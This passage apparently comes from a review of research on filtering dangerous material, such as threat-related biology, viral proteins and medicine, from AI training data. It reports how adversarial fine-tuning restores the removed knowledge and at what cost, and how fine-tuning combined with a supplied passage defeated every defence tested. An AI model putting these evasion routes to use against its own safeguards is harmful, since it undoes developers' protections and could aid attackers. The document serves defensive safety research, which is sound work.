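A bigger limitation is that even the unfiltered model had learned little. The researchers trained it only until it scored 50 percent on the original questions. The results therefore show that filtering can keep a modest amount of knowledge out of a model with limited capabilities, but they don't show how much it would keep out of a far more capable one.

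### Teaching the missing material

For the hostile fine-tuning, O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 papers on the filtered subjects, including some that experts had used to write the test questions, which made the collection very good training material for an attacker. They trained on the papers twice, over about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA.

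The filtered models substantially resisted retraining for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards for language models had typically failed within a few hundred. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, further training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking also quickly lost its effect when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia articles, but the filtered models' scores on the threat-related questions did not change. A developer who adapts a filtered model for customer service would therefore be unlikely to bring back dangerous knowledge by accident, an advantage over refusal training and over most concept erasure in image models.

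Training for 10,000 steps would delay a deliberate attacker only briefly. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run more. The 10,000 steps use 305 million tokens, less than 0.06 percent of the 550 billion used to train the model. That is far less than the effort of training from scratch, which is the standard Creţu and colleagues set.

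The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that misinformation would be harder to overcome than ignorance. They had a language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the altered papers into the last part of training. This added no clear protection and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

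### When the answer is in the prompt

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with each question.

Circuit breaking stopped models from using a supplied passage of dangerous information, because it interferes with how a model processes such text wherever it comes from. A model that was trained without the dangerous knowledge and also had circuit breaking could resist either fine-tuning or a supplied passage. But no combination of defences held when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the passage, because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the passage provided the missing knowledge.

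This matters more as people connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model adds little. That is true for someone who can understand the paper, but a novice may need help choosing between sources and applying them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts find answers in their own field better than novices do, and that the same may hold for models. If so, a filtered model with a search engine would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, but they know of no test of this in large models.

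Image models have a similar weakness, because even GLIDE, which could not draw people, could fill in part of an existing photograph.

### Later tests with other subjects and measures

Several groups have since studied filtering with other kinds of knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology intact. They hid individual medical words and phrases instead of discarding whole documents. A news report about a war could stay in the training data with only its two sentences on a disease outbreak hidden.

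This finer filter removed less knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. It also became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents, the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, was less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

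Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size on the removed subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and stayed small on the rest. They also developed an alternative to training several filtered models, in which what a single model learns about each sensitive subject is steered during training into a separate small module that the developer can later remove. With the module removed, the model resisted a small fine-tuning attack about as well as a filtered one. A company could keep the full version for trusted customers and publish the weights without the modules.

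The evidence on fine-tuning is more mixed. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model had to be fine-tuned on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. They compared filtering the training data with a leading unlearning method, which alters the finished model. Their largest model needed 13 times as much text after training with medical words hidden as it did after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as much after training with whole documents removed, the method used in *Deep Ignorance*.

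Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that filtering was an even smaller obstacle. Their filtered model with 1 billion parameters caught up after training on about 100,000 tokens of medical articles, roughly 1/3,000 of the material used in *Deep Ignorance*. As a second defence, after every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This raised the amount needed to catch up about 20 times, to 2.09 million tokens, with little harm to general ability, but that is still only perhaps a few hundred scientific papers. In their smallest model, it only tripled the amount needed.

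The strongest challenge comes from biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, much as a language model learns from words. Models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting them but about as good at predicting other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost less than $80 in computing.

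| | Removed knowledge | Largest model tested | What the researchers measured | Fine-tuning needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Answers to exam questions | Up to about 305 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Medicine | 1 billion | Prediction of medical articles | 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Prediction of viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens |

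The token counts are not comparable across filters, because a token of protein is a single amino acid and the tests differ in difficulty. A claim such as "resists 300 million tokens" therefore means little without a description of the test. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attack like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for someone who already had the papers.

It is also unclear how resistance changes with model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger models needed more fine-tuning, even as a share of their original training, whereas Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed a smaller share. Rathi and Radford also warn that their trend might reverse, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. All of these controlled experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and leading open models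 are many times larger.

### Why did filtering last longer for text than for pictures?

Better detection is an unlikely explanation, since the word list found 98 percent of the relevant documents in its test and the best method for finding children in pictures found 94 percent. More importantly, the test with the cartoon cat Sprigatito showed that even perfect filtering would not have stopped retraining.

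A more promising reason is that dangerous biology consists of many separate facts, while a child or a cartoon cat has a fairly consistent appearance. Learning how one virus enters a cell does not teach a model how another spreads. O'Brien and colleagues make the related argument that filtering text works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, and less well for general tendencies.

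They tested part of this by fine-tuning language models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text. Those models were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues' results also fit this idea. In one of their mid-sized models, performance on a group of proteins dominated by a single virus family had recovered by the first check, while a more varied group took at least six times as much computing to recover. The comparison between text and pictures is still conjecture, because nobody appears to have removed detailed visual knowledge, such as the anatomy of hundreds of beetle species, and measured how long an image model took to relearn it.

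The scarcity of expert material could also protect text models. Pictures of children are easy to find, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material with real instructions for causing harm should be even harder to assemble. Scarcity cannot explain their result, because they gave the attacker the papers, but it would be an additional obstacle outside the laboratory.

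It is not known how much a scarcity of data would hinder someone trying to restore knowledge left out of a model. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiment, the missing protein sequences were public and the safeguard took few resources to undo, but the experiment did not measure how much harder this would be with scarce data. Scarcity also protects much better against a novice working alone than against a community like the one around Civitai, where one person can do the work and share the retrained model.

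Experiments have confirmed that image models can combine concepts they learned separately, which explains another part of the image results. The filtered models could draw a child wearing glasses even before fine-tuning. Language models might be able to combine knowledge in the same way. Casper and colleagues cite research in which models inferred facts from scattered hints in their training data, and they leave open whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that a filter classifies as harmless.

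The protein models provide mixed evidence. Removing certain virus families from the training data reduced performance mostly on those families, and the models did not readily make up the loss from what they had learned about others. But when Maiwald and colleagues trained a filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it also got better at predicting mutations in viral ones, closing 63 percent of the gap with the original unfiltered model. Related knowledge can evidently replace some of what a filter removes, at least for this task.

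Part of the contrast between text and pictures comes from how the researchers defined success. Creţu and colleagues counted the tries a user needs to get one acceptable picture, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured the share of questions a model answers correctly. On a test with four options per question, a user who could retry until the answer was right would need at most four attempts, so the image measure would make any language model look unsafe.

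The difference in measures also reflects a difference between the harms. Anyone can see whether a picture shows what they asked for and throw away the failures, but a novice following technical instructions cannot easily tell which instructions are wrong. To use invented numbers, if a model gets each step of a 20-step procedure right 90 percent of the time, it gets the whole procedure right only about 12 percent of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). A filter that makes a model somewhat less accurate could therefore be more useful against a complicated project than against a single picture. This is plausible, but the WMDP-Bio questions cannot confirm it because they test separate facts.

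For language models, there is good evidence that the result depends on the measure used, since catching up took 100,000 tokens in one study and up to 305 million in another. Some of that difference may come from the style of the test material. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned medicine from educational web pages, but the test used scientific articles, so a filtered model fine-tuned on such articles may catch up partly by learning how they are written, without learning much medicine. Nobody appears to have applied the same measure to both a filtered language model and a filtered image model, so it is too early to say how much more durable filtering is for text than for images.

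### Which harms filtering suits

Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can build lasting safeguards when it removes whole fields of science or engineering. It has done worse with narrow scientific topics and with simple tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests.

Toxic language is the best-studied failure of this approach. Maini et al. and Li et al. both found that, after safety training, models trained on cleaner text were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on text that included toxic material. Both groups suggested that a model has to learn what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. A model can also produce insults from ordinary words, without any specialist knowledge.

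If the same applied to dangerous knowledge, a filtered model might fail to recognise a question it ought to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their medical models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and found that the result depended on the method of filtering. The model that had never seen the medical words refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with whole medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

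Filtering out sexual text would probably work more like filtering out toxic language than like filtering out virology. A model trained on novels and anatomy lessons has most of the knowledge needed to write an explicit scene, and a few examples could supply the style. A filter strict enough to make a difference would also remove medical advice and serious fiction. This is an inference from the other cases, since none of these studies filtered sexual text.

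Persuasion looks even less suitable for filtering. A model can learn to persuade from advertisements, speeches, court cases and letters between friends, and a developer could not remove all of these without ruining the model for ordinary use. Filtering might still keep out specialised material, such as detailed manuals for a particular kind of fraud, but the model would still learn the general skill.

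Cybersecurity falls somewhere in between. It depends on detailed technical knowledge, which filtering seems suited to removing. But defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers, and a model that writes good software has already learned a lot of it. Roland and colleagues made their models worse at predicting research papers on cybersecurity, but they didn't show that the models could no longer help with an attack.

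### What developers say they do

By August 2025 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful material from training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Developers of biological models have been more specific. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers later improved some of Evo 2's missing abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes.

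OpenAI gave one of the few measured results for a large language model. Wallace and colleagues report that for gpt-oss, the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and also cut several collections of biology texts by about half. To test the cut, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests and whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that the reduction had no substantial effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

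This is a reason not to assume that every filter will work, but it is weak evidence about the effect of removing a subject thoroughly. Half of a large collection of biology papers is still a great many papers, and most facts appear in more than one. The two models may also have differed in other ways. OpenAI could have learned more by training two small models that differed only in the filter, as O'Brien and colleagues did, before choosing a filter for gpt-oss.
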